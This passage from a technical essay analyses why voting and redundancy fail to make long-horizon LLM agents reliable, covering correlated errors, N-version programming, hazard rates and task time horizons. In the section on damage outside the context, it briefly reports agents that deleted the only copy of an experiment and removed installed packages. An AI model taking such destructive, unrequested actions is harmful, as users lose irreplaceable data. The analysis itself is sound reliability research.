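| 0.2 | 3.0% | about 10⁻⁷ |
| 0.5 | 11.7% | 0.05% |
| 0.84 | 17.9% | 0.56% |
| 1 | 20% | 1% |

At the mean correlation that Li and Hai measured, even infinitely many votes would remove only about a tenth of the errors of a model that is right 80 per cent of the time. For a model that is right 99 per cent of the time, a million-step task would need a correlation below about 0.19. The 0.19 figure depends heavily on the bell curve, and a few hundred items per task are too few to show whether the curve still holds for events as rare as one in 20 million.

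The set-up was also unfavourable to voting. The models had to answer in one word with reasoning turned off, which left little room for samples to differ. There were only two possible verdicts, so all wrong votes agreed. When Li and Hai let five models reason about the factual claims, the correlation fell from 1.00, the highest value their method can return, to 0.80 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.60 to 0.98), so the size of the fall is uncertain.

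### Double errors in MAKER's run

Before their main run, Meyerson and colleagues checked for shared errors by having gpt-4.1-mini perform the same 10,000 randomly chosen moves twice. No move was wrong both times, which they took as a sign that the errors were independent enough for voting.

The result is consistent with independence but excludes little else. At an error rate of about one in a thousand, each run of 10,000 moves contains about ten errors, and two independent runs would share one in only about one in a hundred such tests. If three moves in 10,000 always failed, a random sample of 10,000 moves would still include none of them 5 per cent of the time. So at 95 per cent confidence, the test can exclude only values of f above 3 × 10⁻⁴, which is about 6,000 times the limit for a million-step task. An f of that size would account for almost a third of the model's errors, and the full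 puzzle would contain about 300 moves that the model always gets wrong.

The main run was more informative because it covered every move. Meyerson and colleagues counted the moves on which the first two votes were both wrong. If e is a move's error rate, the expected number of these double errors is the number of moves times the average of e². If e were one in a thousand on every move, a million moves should produce about one double error. A larger number shows that some moves are much harder than others.

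Meyerson and colleagues expected one or two double errors but found far more when they kept long replies and used a program to repair malformed ones. Discarding the long and malformed replies removed much of the excess. Replies of more than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly 10 per cent of the time, but they were so rare that keeping them hardly changed the average error rate or the lead the formula required. The average error rate therefore did not reveal the excess of double errors, which mattered most for voting.

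Move 10,241, which took 18 votes, is an example of such a hard step. MAKER writes each peg as a list of disks from bottom to top. One peg held disk 14 at the bottom and disk 2 at the top, and the right move was to put disk 2 on disk 13. In both competing wrong answers, the model read the list from the wrong end, took disk 14 for the top disk, and so moved disk 13 onto it.

The two wrong answers contained the same move but different positions. One placed disk 13 at the beginning of the list and the other at the end, so MAKER counted them as separate candidates and split the votes for a shared mistake. Both positions broke the rule against placing a larger disk on a smaller one, but MAKER's format check did not test for that. Samples drawn after the decision put the right answer even further ahead, so the vote was close but the error was not systematic.

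### Where wrong modal answers are rare

Voting did work on MAKER's steps, and the design of the task helps explain why. Every call applied one of the same two rules to a different position. If the model had misunderstood a rule, it would have failed on a large share of the moves, and a test on a few hundred would have revealed the problem. The remaining errors were mostly slips in replies of several hundred tokens, which are long enough for samples to diverge even at a temperature of 0.1. Samples can't diverge in this way when the reply is a one-word verdict, which may be why Li and Hai found much higher correlations at the higher temperature of 0.7.

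Voting should therefore work best when all steps are variations of one procedure, the model performs that procedure easily, and a test can cover every kind of step. An agent that repairs software or researches a question takes many kinds of steps, and success on one kind is weak evidence that the model's most common answer will be correct on another.

*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* finds that success rates vary between prompts, and that the number of very hard problems falls only slowly as the success rate approaches zero, roughly as a power law. Bay and Yearick reproduce this kind of tail with a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. If success rates follow such a curve and the average error rate is 1 per cent, an ordinary correlation of 0.05 between samples corresponds to an f of about 7 × 10⁻⁸, and a million-step task with unlimited votes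 would succeed 93 per cent of the time. At a correlation of 0.1, f is about 5 × 10⁻⁵, and the same task would practically never succeed.

On hard questions, a model's most frequent answer is often wrong. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) tested two small models on 198 graduate-level science questions from the GPQA Diamond benchmark. Majority voting reduced accuracy on 56.6 per cent of the questions for one model and 65.7 per cent for the other, whose accuracy without voting was barely better than guessing.

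Whole agent tasks also vary widely in difficulty. In *Blind Spots* (2026), GLM-5.2 solved 72.8 per cent of a set of command-line tasks on a single attempt and 92 per cent at least once in 32 attempts, but never solved the other 8 per cent. These figures do not show how many of the tasks it did solve were solved less than half the time, and a vote among its attempts could fail on those too.

Reasoning before answering helps, but it also makes the remaining errors more alike. Fortuna and Bertalanič had most of the models they tested answer first and explain afterwards, and going from one sample to 30 changed those models' accuracy by at most 1 point. Two models that reasoned first gained 7.2 and 2.8 points.

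Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, isolated the effect of reasoning by turning it on and off in two Qwen3 models. On average over five benchmarks, fewer than half of eight samples were right on 37 per cent of problems without reasoning and on 14 per cent with it. But wrong samples agreed with one another more often with reasoning. For the smaller model on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, the chance that two wrong answers matched rose from 38 to 51 per cent. The two effects roughly cancelled, and on MATH-500 voting achieved about a quarter of the improvement still possible, with or without reasoning.

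*Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) found that larger models gave the same wrong answer in every sample at least as often as smaller ones. Comparing samples cannot reveal these errors because the samples all agree. Althoubi also tried weighting votes by signs of the model's confidence, such as the probability it assigned to its answer. Weighting was not reliably better than a plain majority vote in any of 280 combinations of method, model and benchmark.

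Systematic errors are repeatable, which is one advantage they have over the random faults of a noisy gate. Once someone notices that £12.70 became £13, a clearer instruction or a worked example may correct every invoice of that kind. But voting will not reveal the mistake, so someone has to find it another way.

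## Whether different models or prompts restore independence

Ordinary software has the same weakness as a step whose most common answer is wrong. A bug makes a program fail every time an input triggers it, so three copies fail together and a vote among them returns the wrong result. In 1978 Chen and Avizienis proposed N-version programming as a remedy. Several teams write programs from the same specification without talking to one another, and a voter selects the output that most of the programs produce. The method is as reliable as predicted in theory only if the teams make unrelated mistakes.

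### Twenty-seven programs for one specification

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether programs written separately fail independently. Knight and Leveson asked 27 students at two universities to each write a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. The students worked separately, and each program had to pass 200 random tests before it entered the experiment. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on the same million random inputs and compared their outputs with those of a trusted reference program.

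Most of the programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9 per cent of the inputs. If the programs had failed independently at their individual rates, two or more would have failed together on about 126 inputs. They did so on 1,255, and on two inputs eight programs failed at once.

The shared mistakes were subtle. For example, three points lie on a straight line if the angle at one of them is 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one student forgot one of these two cases. This mistake made one program fail on 231 inputs and another on 37, and the first program failed on all of those 37 too. Knight and Leveson did not blame the specification, which they had already corrected after an earlier experiment. Each shared fault they examined involved students from both universities, so a difference between the universities does not explain the overlap.

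Majority voting among three of these programs still cut the average failure rate to about a tenth of that of single programs, according to *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001). But some groups of three were considerably less reliable than some single programs.

### Why separate work does not give independent failures

A year earlier, Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had shown why separate teams should be expected to fail together. Let θ(x) be the probability that a randomly chosen team's program fails on input x. Two teams that work independently both fail on x with probability θ(x)². For an input drawn at random, the probability that both fail is therefore

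E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

The first term on the right is the probability of joint failure if failures were independent. The variance is zero only if all inputs are equally hard, and otherwise it raises that probability. Bay and Yearick's correlation between repeated samples also comes from differences in difficulty between inputs, with one model's samples in place of a population of programmers.

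Littlewood and colleagues give an example with five possible inputs. One of them makes up 99 per cent of use and never causes a failure. The other four are rare, and between 10 and 70 per cent of programs fail on each. A single program fails 0.58 per cent of the time. Two programs fail together 0.37 per cent of the time, about 110 times as often as the 0.0034 per cent expected if their failures were independent.

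Adding more programs would not help in this example. Most programs are wrong on two of the rare inputs, and those two inputs make up 0.85 per cent of use. A majority vote among a very large number of programs would fail on exactly those two, and so would fail more often than a single program.

Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the argument to teams that use different methods. If method A has difficulty θ_A(x) and method B has difficulty θ_B(x), one program of each kind will both fail with probability

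E[θ_A θ_B] = E[θ_A] E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

Methods with opposite weaknesses can fail together less often than if their failures were independent, because a covariance, unlike a variance, can be negative. Suppose each method fails half the time on 1 per cent of inputs and never on the rest. If the hard inputs are the same for both methods, both programs fail on 0.25 per cent of inputs. If the hard inputs are unrelated, the figure is 0.0025 per cent, and if they never overlap, it is zero.

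It is hard to verify that two methods differ this much. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify assuming independence at the very low failure rates life-critical software requires. A million-step task needs similarly low rates.

### How often models share wrong answers

If several models vote on each step of an agent's work, they could correct one another's systematic errors. Suppose three models each have a wrong modal answer on a share f of the steps, and a step fails if at least two of them are wrong. If their bad steps were independent, about 3f² of the steps would fail. For a 95 per cent chance of completing a million steps, f would then have to be below about one in 7,600, compared with one in 20 million for a single model. But if each pair of models shares a tenth of its bad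 steps, most of this benefit is lost, because f has to be below one in 2 million at best.

Current models share many of their errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared models' answers to multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards. Among 71 models on Helm, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong option 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent if they had picked wrong options at random. Among 349 models on Hugging Face's leaderboard, the figures were 42 per cent and 13 per cent.

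Shared origins explain some of this agreement. Two models from the same developer agreed on wrong answers more often, by 2.2 percentage points on Helm and 6.6 points on the Hugging Face leaderboard. Pairs in which both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average also agreed more often, by about 13.5 points on Helm and 5 points on the Hugging Face leaderboard. According to Kim and colleagues, *Great Models Think Alike* (Goel et al., 2025) used a measure that corrects for accuracy and takes into account the probabilities models assign to each option, and also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes.

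Part of the agreement probably comes from the questions. If one wrong option is much more plausible than the others, models may choose it even if they have nothing else in common. These studies also measure how often two models agree when both are wrong, not how often both are wrong. Both kinds of overlap make voting less reliable.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, which found that failing models chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time, also tested a vote among 15 models. The vote was right on 84.3 per cent of 305 questions, while the best single model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was right on 90.5 per cent. The vote beat the models' average of 74.6 per cent, but 15 independent voters with that average would have reached about 98 per cent. Weighting all the models equally also lowered the result, since the weakest were right less than 60 per cent of the time.

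At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4 per cent of the questions. The paper interprets this as knowledge that the group has but voting cannot extract. The figure is weak evidence for that, because with four options per question, 15 models guessing at random would include at least one right answer 98.7 per cent of the time.

Li and Hai measured how often models fail on the same items, using the approve-or-reject tasks on which repeated samples of one model had a mean correlation of 0.84. For open models from different families, the average correlation was 0.58 on items that deserved approval and 0.60 on items that deserved rejection. With an error rate of 5 per cent per model, their formula for an infinitely large vote gives:

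| Correlation | Error left after unlimited votes |
|---|---|
| 0.84 (one model sampled repeatedly) | 3.6% |
| 0.60 (different families) | 1.7% |
| 0.58 (different families) | 1.5% |
| 0.24 (the least correlated pairs) | 0.04% |
| 0.095 | 0.000005%, enough for a million steps |

Using different model families thus cuts the remaining error by more than half, but that error is still thousands of times higher than the 3.4 per million that the Six Sigma Agent claims at the same starting error rate. The figure for the least correlated pairs suggests that choosing the right models matters more than having many. But it comes from the bottom 5 per cent of Li and Hai's reported range, and a large committee in which every pair is so weakly correlated may not exist.

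Li and Hai measured these correlations on screening tasks, not on agent steps, so the figures may not apply to an agent's work.

### Different prompts

Paraphrasing a prompt changes the probabilities of a model's answers, so it can change the most common answer from wrong to right or from right to wrong. When a program draws equally many votes from several prompts, the vote settles on the answer with the highest average probability across them. Suppose a model misreads an instruction to round invoices down in 80 per cent of samples with the original wording, and in 30 and 10 per cent with two paraphrases. The average is 40 per cent, so with enough votes the right amount wins. If the rates for the paraphrases were 70 and 60 per cent instead, the average would be 70 per cent, and adding votes would make the wrong amount more likely to win.

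Littlewood and colleagues describe an older experiment in which Ammann and Knight reran each missile program that failed on a slightly altered input. Depending on the fault, the second attempt failed anywhere from 0 to 99 per cent of the time. By analogy, rewording a prompt should help with an error that depends on one phrase but do little about a false belief or a missing fact.

For language models, the closest evidence comes from Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*. Twelve models wrote programs for 224 contest problems in five programming languages. One prompt simply requested a program, another told the model to reason step by step, and a third encouraged unconventional solutions. After discarding programs that failed a few basic tests, Nogueira and colleagues simulated votes among the rest.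 They then divided the gain from voting by the gain that independent failures would have given:

| What varies | Three programs, same | Three programs, mixed | Five programs, same | Five programs, mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 41% | 44% | 42% | 44% |
| Programming language | 37% | 44% | 37% | 44% |
| Model | 27% | 44% | 24% | 44% |

Mixing the prompts added only two or three percentage points. The programs in each row could still differ in the other two respects, so the 27 per cent for a single model already includes any benefit from varying prompts and languages. Nitarach's test on olympiad problems also found no clear benefit from mixing prompts.

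Some systems give copies of a model different roles. In *DIANOIA* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a minimalist, a sceptic and an explorer of unusual methods proposed solutions, which reviewers then assessed. If reviewers erred independently, errors in choosing among the proposals should fall exponentially with the number of reviewers. On short Python problems, three reviewers instead of one raised accuracy from 84.6 to 85.8 per cent and used about 2.6 times as many tokens.

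### Different models

Changing the model had the largest effect on the contest problems. All twelve models gained more from voting with other models than from voting with more of their own programs. The best pair was gpt-oss-120b and Gemini 2.0 Flash, whose failures overlapped least. It achieved 59 per cent of the possible gain with three programs and 69 per cent with five.

But no combination beat the best single model. The most reliable pair, GPT-4.1 mini and gpt-oss-120b, solved 97 per cent of the problems in the simulated votes, while gpt-oss-120b alone solved 98 per cent. Results may differ for current frontier models, since most of the twelve models were small or already old, and Nogueira and colleagues had excluded problems that were very easy or very hard for earlier models.

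They also inspected about 650 faulty programs by hand and found that different failures often had the same cause. One problem required working out which values on a grid were connected. The 34 partly correct programs for it failed 16 different combinations of tests, but most relied on the same shortcut, using overall quantities such as the grid's dimensions instead of its layout. Comparing failed tests can therefore make mistakes look more diverse than they are.

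In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated Knight and Leveson's experiment with the same specification. They combined 23 models with five agent systems, such as Claude Code and Codex, and three programming languages. Of 69 attempts, 48 produced a program that passed the 200 entry tests. Two or more of these programs failed together on 429 of a million random inputs, whereas independence predicts 115.

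Voting nevertheless removed about two thirds of the failures. A single program failed on 387 inputs on average, and a majority vote among three failed on 131. If the failures had been independent, the vote would have failed about 0.3 times per million inputs.

One mistake accounts for nearly all of the remaining failures. The specification asks whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, which depends on the smallest circle that contains them. Many programs instead computed the circle that passes through all three points, which can be larger. Judging from the failure counts, about 18 of the 48 programs made this mistake. A group of three failed on about 419 inputs if at least two members had made it, and almost never failed otherwise. Larger groups would help, because the mistaken programs were a minority. A vote among all 48 would get these inputs right by about 30 to 18.

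A second model may be more useful for detecting errors than for outvoting them. Knight and Leveson describe a flap-control system on the Airbus A310 that disconnected itself when its two programs disagreed, and a Swedish railway system that turned the signals red. Suppose two models each make errors on 5 per cent of yes-or-no decisions, with a correlation of 0.6. In Li and Hai's model of the votes, both are wrong about 1.6 per cent of the time, compared with 0.25 per cent if their errors were independent. Stopping at every disagreement would catch about 69 per cent of the first model's errors, with one extra call per step. But the agent would stop on about 7 per cent of its steps, so in a million-step task it would need a way to settle about 70,000 disagreements.

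### Different methods and tools

Littlewood and Miller's result suggests that the best partner for a model is one that solves the problem in a different way. Using a different programming language does not guarantee this, since a model can write the same wrong circle formula in Pascal or Rust. Ron and colleagues compared pairs of programs in which both had failed at least once. Of the pairs written in different languages, 55 per cent failed on exactly the same inputs, compared with 63 per cent of those in the same language. The figures were 55 per cent for pairs from different agent systems and 65 per cent for pairs from the same system. Mixing languages also brought only a modest gain in the contest problems.

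Engineers go further when they give an aircraft instruments that measure its speed or altitude by different physical principles. An agent might similarly add up the lines of an invoice in one attempt and look up the payment in the bank records in another. These methods can fail for unrelated reasons. If one attempt instead does the arithmetic in text and the other runs a short program, they are unlikely to make the same calculation error, but both will be wrong if the model misread the rounding rule before choosing a tool. The experiments with languages and agent systems don't test methods as different as checking an invoice against bank records, so their small gains don't show how much a larger change of method could achieve.

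### Different information

Some errors recur across models because the models all lack the same information, and neither switching between them nor paraphrasing the prompt supplies it. The hardest questions in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* included two about a resolution whose text was not in the prompt and one about a court ruling too recent to be in the models' training data.

Copies of the same software can also fail at different times if they are in different states. Littlewood and colleagues report that pairs of Tandem computers running the same programs survived 82 per cent of software failures, because many of these failures occurred only in particular states, and the two machines did not reach those states in the same way. Agents that have read different files or kept different notes might likewise avoid some shared errors.

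But a majority vote is a poor way to use information that only a few voters have. On 22 of the 305 legal questions, only one to three models were right, so they were heavily outnumbered. Similarly, if two of five agents have read a new ruling and the other three rely on the old law, the vote follows the old law. Giving the ruling to all five solves this problem, but if the ruling is easy to misread, all five may misread it in the same way.

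## Error rates that change along a trajectory

At its thousandth step, an agent reads a record of 999 earlier steps and works on files it has changed itself. Its error rate may therefore depend on the kind of step, how many steps came before it, and what happened in them.

The hazard at a step is the probability that the trajectory fails there, given that it has not failed before. By the product rule, the probability of getting through n steps with hazards h₁, h₂ and so on is

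(1 − h₁)(1 − h₂) … (1 − hₙ)

For small hazards this is close to e to the power −(h₁ + h₂ + … + hₙ). The hazard may stay constant, rise or fall:

| Hazard over the first 1,000 steps | Chance of no failure in 1,000 steps | Chance of then surviving 1,000 more |
|---|---|---|
| Constant at 0.1% | 37% | 37% |
| Rises steadily from 0.1% to 0.5% | 5% | 0.1%, if the rise continues |
| Falls steadily from 0.1% to 0.02% | 55% | 82%, if it stays at 0.02% |

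All three give a success rate of about 95 per cent over the first 50 steps, so a short test could not distinguish them.

Threshold theorems can still apply when the error rate changes along a trajectory. Von Neumann's weaker assumption lets a part's fault rate depend on the state of the machine, provided the rate stays below a limit in every state. If a single sample's error rate never exceeds 0.5 per cent, however long the trajectory, first-to-ahead-by-3 voting reduces the error rate to at most about one in 8 million per step, even if all the wrong samples agree. But if the single-sample error rate kept rising by 0.4 percentage points every 1,000 steps, it would pass 50 per cent after about 125,000 steps, and voting would then increase the error rate. For voting to work over a million steps, the single-sample error rate must stay below a limit even late in the run and after something has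 gone wrong.

Earlier steps can raise the error rate of later ones by making the context longer, leaving mistakes in it, committing the agent to wrong assumptions and changing the environment.

### The length of the context

Du, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, lengthened prompts without making the relevant facts harder to find. They put the facts of a problem at the start, the question at the end and filler in between. With 30,000 tokens, the small open model Llama 3.1 8B could repeat the facts and the question word for word for 970 of 1,000 multiple-choice problems, but its accuracy was 24 per cent lower than on the short versions.

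The loss remained when the filler was blank space, and even when a mask stopped the model from attending to the filler, so that only the distance between the facts and the question changed. With 30,000 masked tokens, Llama's accuracy at adding three numbers from a list fell from 97 to 47 per cent. Larger commercial models of the time lost much less. With 30,000 tokens of blank space, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 still added the numbers perfectly. On school mathematics problems, GPT-4o lost 7 percentage points and Gemini 2.0 gained 6.

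This effect is limited because a context window has a maximum size. A developer can measure the error rate with a full window and treat it as an upper bound. Once the window is full, however, the surrounding program has to delete or summarise part of the record, which can cause other errors.

### Mistakes in the record

An agent's record also contains its past mistakes. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) tested whether reading these mistakes causes new ones. Models received a dictionary that assigned a number between −99 and 99 to each of many five-letter words. In each turn, the model received one word and had to add its number to a running total. A turn counted as correct if the model updated its previous total correctly, even if that total was already wrong.

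Almost all the models Sinha and colleagues tested made the first addition nearly perfectly, but accuracy per turn fell over the run. The best model, Qwen3-32B, made at least one mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. To find out why, the researchers replaced the models' earlier replies with artificial ones in the same format, chose what share of them would be wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. With an error-free history, any loss since the first turn had to come from length. If accuracy fell further as they inserted more errors, the errors caused the additional loss.

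Both effects appeared. Very large models such as Kimi-K2 and DeepSeek-V3 lost little accuracy from length alone and were nearly perfect at turn 100 after an error-free history. But they too became less accurate as the share of wrong replies in the history rose. Sinha and colleagues call this self-conditioning and suggest that it happens because models are trained to continue a text in the most likely way, so they tend to continue a text full of mistakes with another mistake.

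Reasoning before each answer removed the effect in this task. Qwen3 models with reasoning enabled kept a stable accuracy at turn 100 even when every earlier answer was wrong. This may be because reinforcement learning had trained them to succeed at tasks rather than just continue a text. Another possible cause is that they started each calculation afresh, since their reasoning did not refer back to earlier answers. Deleting the history helped models without reasoning, but telling them to check their own answers did not fully work.

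Self-conditioning cannot lower the chance of an error-free run, because the context contains no errors until the first one occurs. Voting also limits self-conditioning if the program records only the winning answer at each step, since errors that lose the vote then stay out of the context of later calls. But a wrong answer that wins enters the context of every later sample and becomes a common cause of failure.

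Evidence from realistic work comes from Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*. They studied 2,518 trajectories, mostly from software repair and from tasks in a computer terminal, with human annotators marking the first mistake in each run. They used labels for every step to compare what happened after right and wrong steps:

| Kind of task | Next step wrong after a right step | Next step wrong after a wrong step |
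|---|---|---|
| Software repair | 3.0% | 40.4% |
| Computer terminal | 5.3% | 58.1% |

On the terminal tasks, the error rate after a wrong step exceeds one half, and voting fails above that rate if all wrong samples agree. Difficult tasks probably explain some of the increase, since an agent makes many errors on them whether or not one causes the next. But Sinha and colleagues edited histories to differ only in their errors, so errors can cause further errors, at least in models that do not reason first.

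### Assumptions that later steps inherit

A wrong assumption can spoil a trajectory without making later steps look worse. If an agent decides early on that a column of dates uses the American format, it may write ten queries that are correct for American dates but return wrong results. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage* (2026) describes how an early mistake survives in a table, a plan or a piece of code, and later steps treat it as correct. It adds that agents tend to make local repairs instead of rechecking the assumption. Votes at later steps cannot correct the assumption either.

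Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, split instructions into pieces and had a simulated user reveal at most one per turn. In one problem, the user first asks how long until Jay is ready for a snowball fight, and only later says how many snowballs he wants, how fast he makes them and how fast they melt. The average score of 15 models fell from 90 per cent when given the whole instruction at once to 65 per cent when given it in pieces. The models filled gaps with assumptions, proposed complete answers too early and then relied on those answers when new information arrived.

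Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) dispute this reading in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*. They attribute the drop in performance to a gap between what users mean and how models interpret them, rather than to a lack of capability. That would make it a problem of specification, but the effect on a trajectory is the same, since later steps build on an early misreading.

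Newer models still have the problem. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*, repeated the test on five models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Grok 4.5. On a scale from 0 to 1, scores were 0.14 (GPT-5.6 Luna) to 0.22 (Qwen3-14B) lower in conversation than with complete instructions. They then replayed each conversation, keeping the user messages but replacing all the model's earlier replies with "Acknowledged". On tasks with a right or wrong result, this turned 51 per cent of failures into successes and 15 per cent of successes into failures. Replacements as long as the original replies had almost the same average effect as short ones, so the content of the replies mattered, not just their length.

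These percentages somewhat overstate the influence of history, because a replay can change the result by chance. Li and colleagues ran 60 of their strongest edits to single replies three times each, and 17 did not have the same kind of effect every time, even at a temperature of 0. The models also had at most 1,000 tokens per reply, which left little room for reasoning.

Looking ahead can protect an agent from bad early choices. *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan* (2026) examined planning in environments where every action has a fixed result. Agents that chose the best-looking next step rarely recovered from an early error, while those that first worked out where their options would lead stayed on a correct path for longer and recovered from errors at any point in the task.

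### Damage outside the context

Steps also change the environment for later steps. An agent may fill a disk, delete a file or make a program so tangled that each further change is harder. Rahman and colleagues describe a trajectory in which an agent ran out of disk space and deleted the largest directory it could find, which held the only copy of a long-running experiment. Another agent deleted its environment's installed packages.

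Correct steps can also make later ones harder. For example, as a program grows, each change can break it in more ways. These effects have no natural limit like the size of a context window, and a new prompt does not undo them because the damage is in the files. When several agents share a task, such errors can also spread between them.

This problem doesn't arise in the Towers of Hanoi, where all legal positions are about equally easy to continue from. That helps explain why MAKER's error rate per move stayed flat.

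### Recovery

An agent may notice a mistake and undo it, whereas most of the calculations above treat the first error as final. Suppose that an agent is either in a sound state or a damaged one. At each step it moves from sound to damaged with probability a, and back with probability b. If D is the probability that it is damaged now, the probability one step later is

D′ = (1 − b)D + a(1 − D)

D settles at a/(a + b), and its distance from that value shrinks by a factor of 1 − a − b per step. With a = 0.1 per cent and b = 5 per cent, the agent spends about 2 per cent of its time in the damaged state, in episodes that last 20 steps on average. Without recovery, damage is permanent:

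| Length of the run | Damaged at the end, with recovery | Damaged at the end, without recovery |
|---|---|---|
| 100 steps | 1.9% | 9.5% |
| 1,000 steps | 2.0% | 63% |
| 10,000 steps | 2.0% | 99.995% |

Von Neumann's memory is the special case in which a correct state becomes wrong and a wrong state is repaired with the same probability ε, so its share of wrong states settles at one half. An agent's share is lower only because it is more likely to repair a wrong state than to corrupt a correct one.

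Recovery works well together with voting, which lowers a. If voting reduces a to one in a million and b is still 5 per cent, the agent has a 99.998 per cent chance of being sound at the end of a million-step run, compared with 37 per cent without recovery.

The model applies to tasks where only the final state counts, such as writing a program that has to work at the end, but not to making a million payments, where each step taken in the damaged state may send money to the wrong account. Some damage also cannot be repaired. In a run of 100,000 steps, the agent above would enter the damaged state about 98 times. If one in 100 of these episodes is irreversible, the run has only a 38 per cent chance of avoiding permanent damage.

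Recovery rates depend on the task. Rahman and colleagues found that agents still solved the task in only 30.5 per cent of the runs that contained a mistake. The figure was 72 per cent in software repair, where failing tests and error messages exposed mistakes that the agents' own reasoning mostly overlooked. It was 19 per cent in terminal tasks, where agents usually noticed that something was wrong but had less help from the environment in finding and confirming a repair. When nothing was visibly broken, agents caught their first mistake without help only about one time in seven.

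Counting wrong steps can make recovery look easier than it is. By the figures above, a streak of wrong steps lasts about two steps on average. But in 84 per cent of failed runs, the last step was correct when judged on its own. An agent can return to sensible steps without repairing what it broke, so the "damaged" state in the model has to include correct steps that build on earlier errors.

*ASIWorld* (2026) shows the same dependence on feedback in a simulated world where agents gather food, build and fight. Every agent that ran short of food eventually found some, and every builder whose site the program rejected eventually found a valid one. The agents did worse at preparing for later stages and remembering details from the instructions, tasks in which no error message prompted them.

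Huang and colleagues report more favourable figures, which show that many trajectories succeed despite errors. They found local errors in 54.3 per cent of the successful multi-agent traces they studied. Agents repaired or worked around 72.2 per cent of the errors whose fate was clear. The 72.2 per cent figure is not a general recovery rate, because the count excludes, by definition, errors that decided the outcome of a run.

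### Success rates on whole tasks

One might hope to read the shape of the hazard from data on tasks of different lengths. The best-known data come from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* compares agents' success on more than a hundred software tasks with the time that human experts need for them. An agent's 50 per cent time horizon, T, is the human time at which a fitted curve gives it an even chance of success. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) gives the curve, which one can rewrite for a task of human time t as

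success rate = 1 / (1 + (t/T)^β)

where β controls how steeply success falls with length.

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, noticed that a simpler curve fits about as well:

success rate = 2^(−t/T)

This curve follows from a constant hazard per minute of human time, which makes T a half-life, as in radioactive decay. Doubling a task's length squares the success rate. An agent with a 50 per cent horizon of one hour would have an 80 per cent horizon of about 19 minutes and a 99 per cent horizon of about 52 seconds. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, METR had measured a 50 per cent horizon of 59 minutes and an 80 per cent horizon of 15 minutes, compared with the formula's prediction of 19 minutes for the latter. Ord took the fit as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many subtasks, that failing any one of them fails the task, and that agents of the time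 were not good at recovering from earlier mistakes.

Hamilton (2026) then fitted a curve that allows the hazard to change, the Weibull distribution. In terms of the 50 per cent horizon it is

success rate = 2^(−(t/T)^κ)

where κ = 1 means a constant hazard, κ above 1 a rising one and κ below 1 a falling one. Hamilton found κ below 1 for every model, between 0.6 and 0.9 for the best ones, and about 0.37 for humans. Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, accepted this result and gave up the constant hazard, citing a typical κ of about 0.6. The choice hardly matters near the horizon but a great deal far from it:

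| Task length compared with T | κ = 1 | κ = 0.6 | κ = 0.37 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One hundredth | 99.3% | 96% | 88% |
| One tenth | 93% | 84% | 74% |
| Equal | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Four times | 6% | 20% | 31% |
| Ten times | 0.1% | 6% | 20% |

With κ = 0.6, an agent with a 50 per cent horizon of one hour has a 99 per cent horizon of about three seconds. METR's curve fits the data about as well as Hamilton's, but Ord reports that METR's gives 99 per cent horizons about 20 times as long. He concludes that 99 per cent horizons are deeply uncertain.

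### How mixed tasks imitate a falling hazard

A hazard curve can fall even if no agent becomes safer as it works. Suppose that half of all tasks are hard, with a constant hazard of 1 per cent per step, and half are easy, with a constant hazard of 0.01 per cent. Trajectories on hard tasks tend to fail sooner, so the survivors are increasingly on easy tasks. The average hazard among survivors therefore falls from 0.5 per cent at the start to 0.28 per cent after 100 steps and 0.017 per cent after 500.

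Ord had mentioned this possibility in a footnote to his first paper. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) argues more generally that data across tasks cannot distinguish a hazard that changes within a task from differences between tasks. Repeated runs of the same task can distinguish them, because if those runs fail less often per step after, say, step 500 than before it, differences between tasks cannot be the reason.

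There is good evidence that the tasks differ. METR reports that an agent based on GPT-5, with a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, always solved about a third of the tasks that take people 90 minutes to 3 hours, always failed another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If all these tasks had the same constant hazard per minute, then with six attempts at each, the agent would have succeeded every time on at most about 7 per cent and failed every time on at most about 5 per cent.

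The difference also affects the published horizons. For a recent model, *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* puts the 80 per cent horizon at around 110 minutes for tasks of average difficulty for their length, and at about 5 minutes for a random task of a given length. METR's own estimate is 42 minutes.

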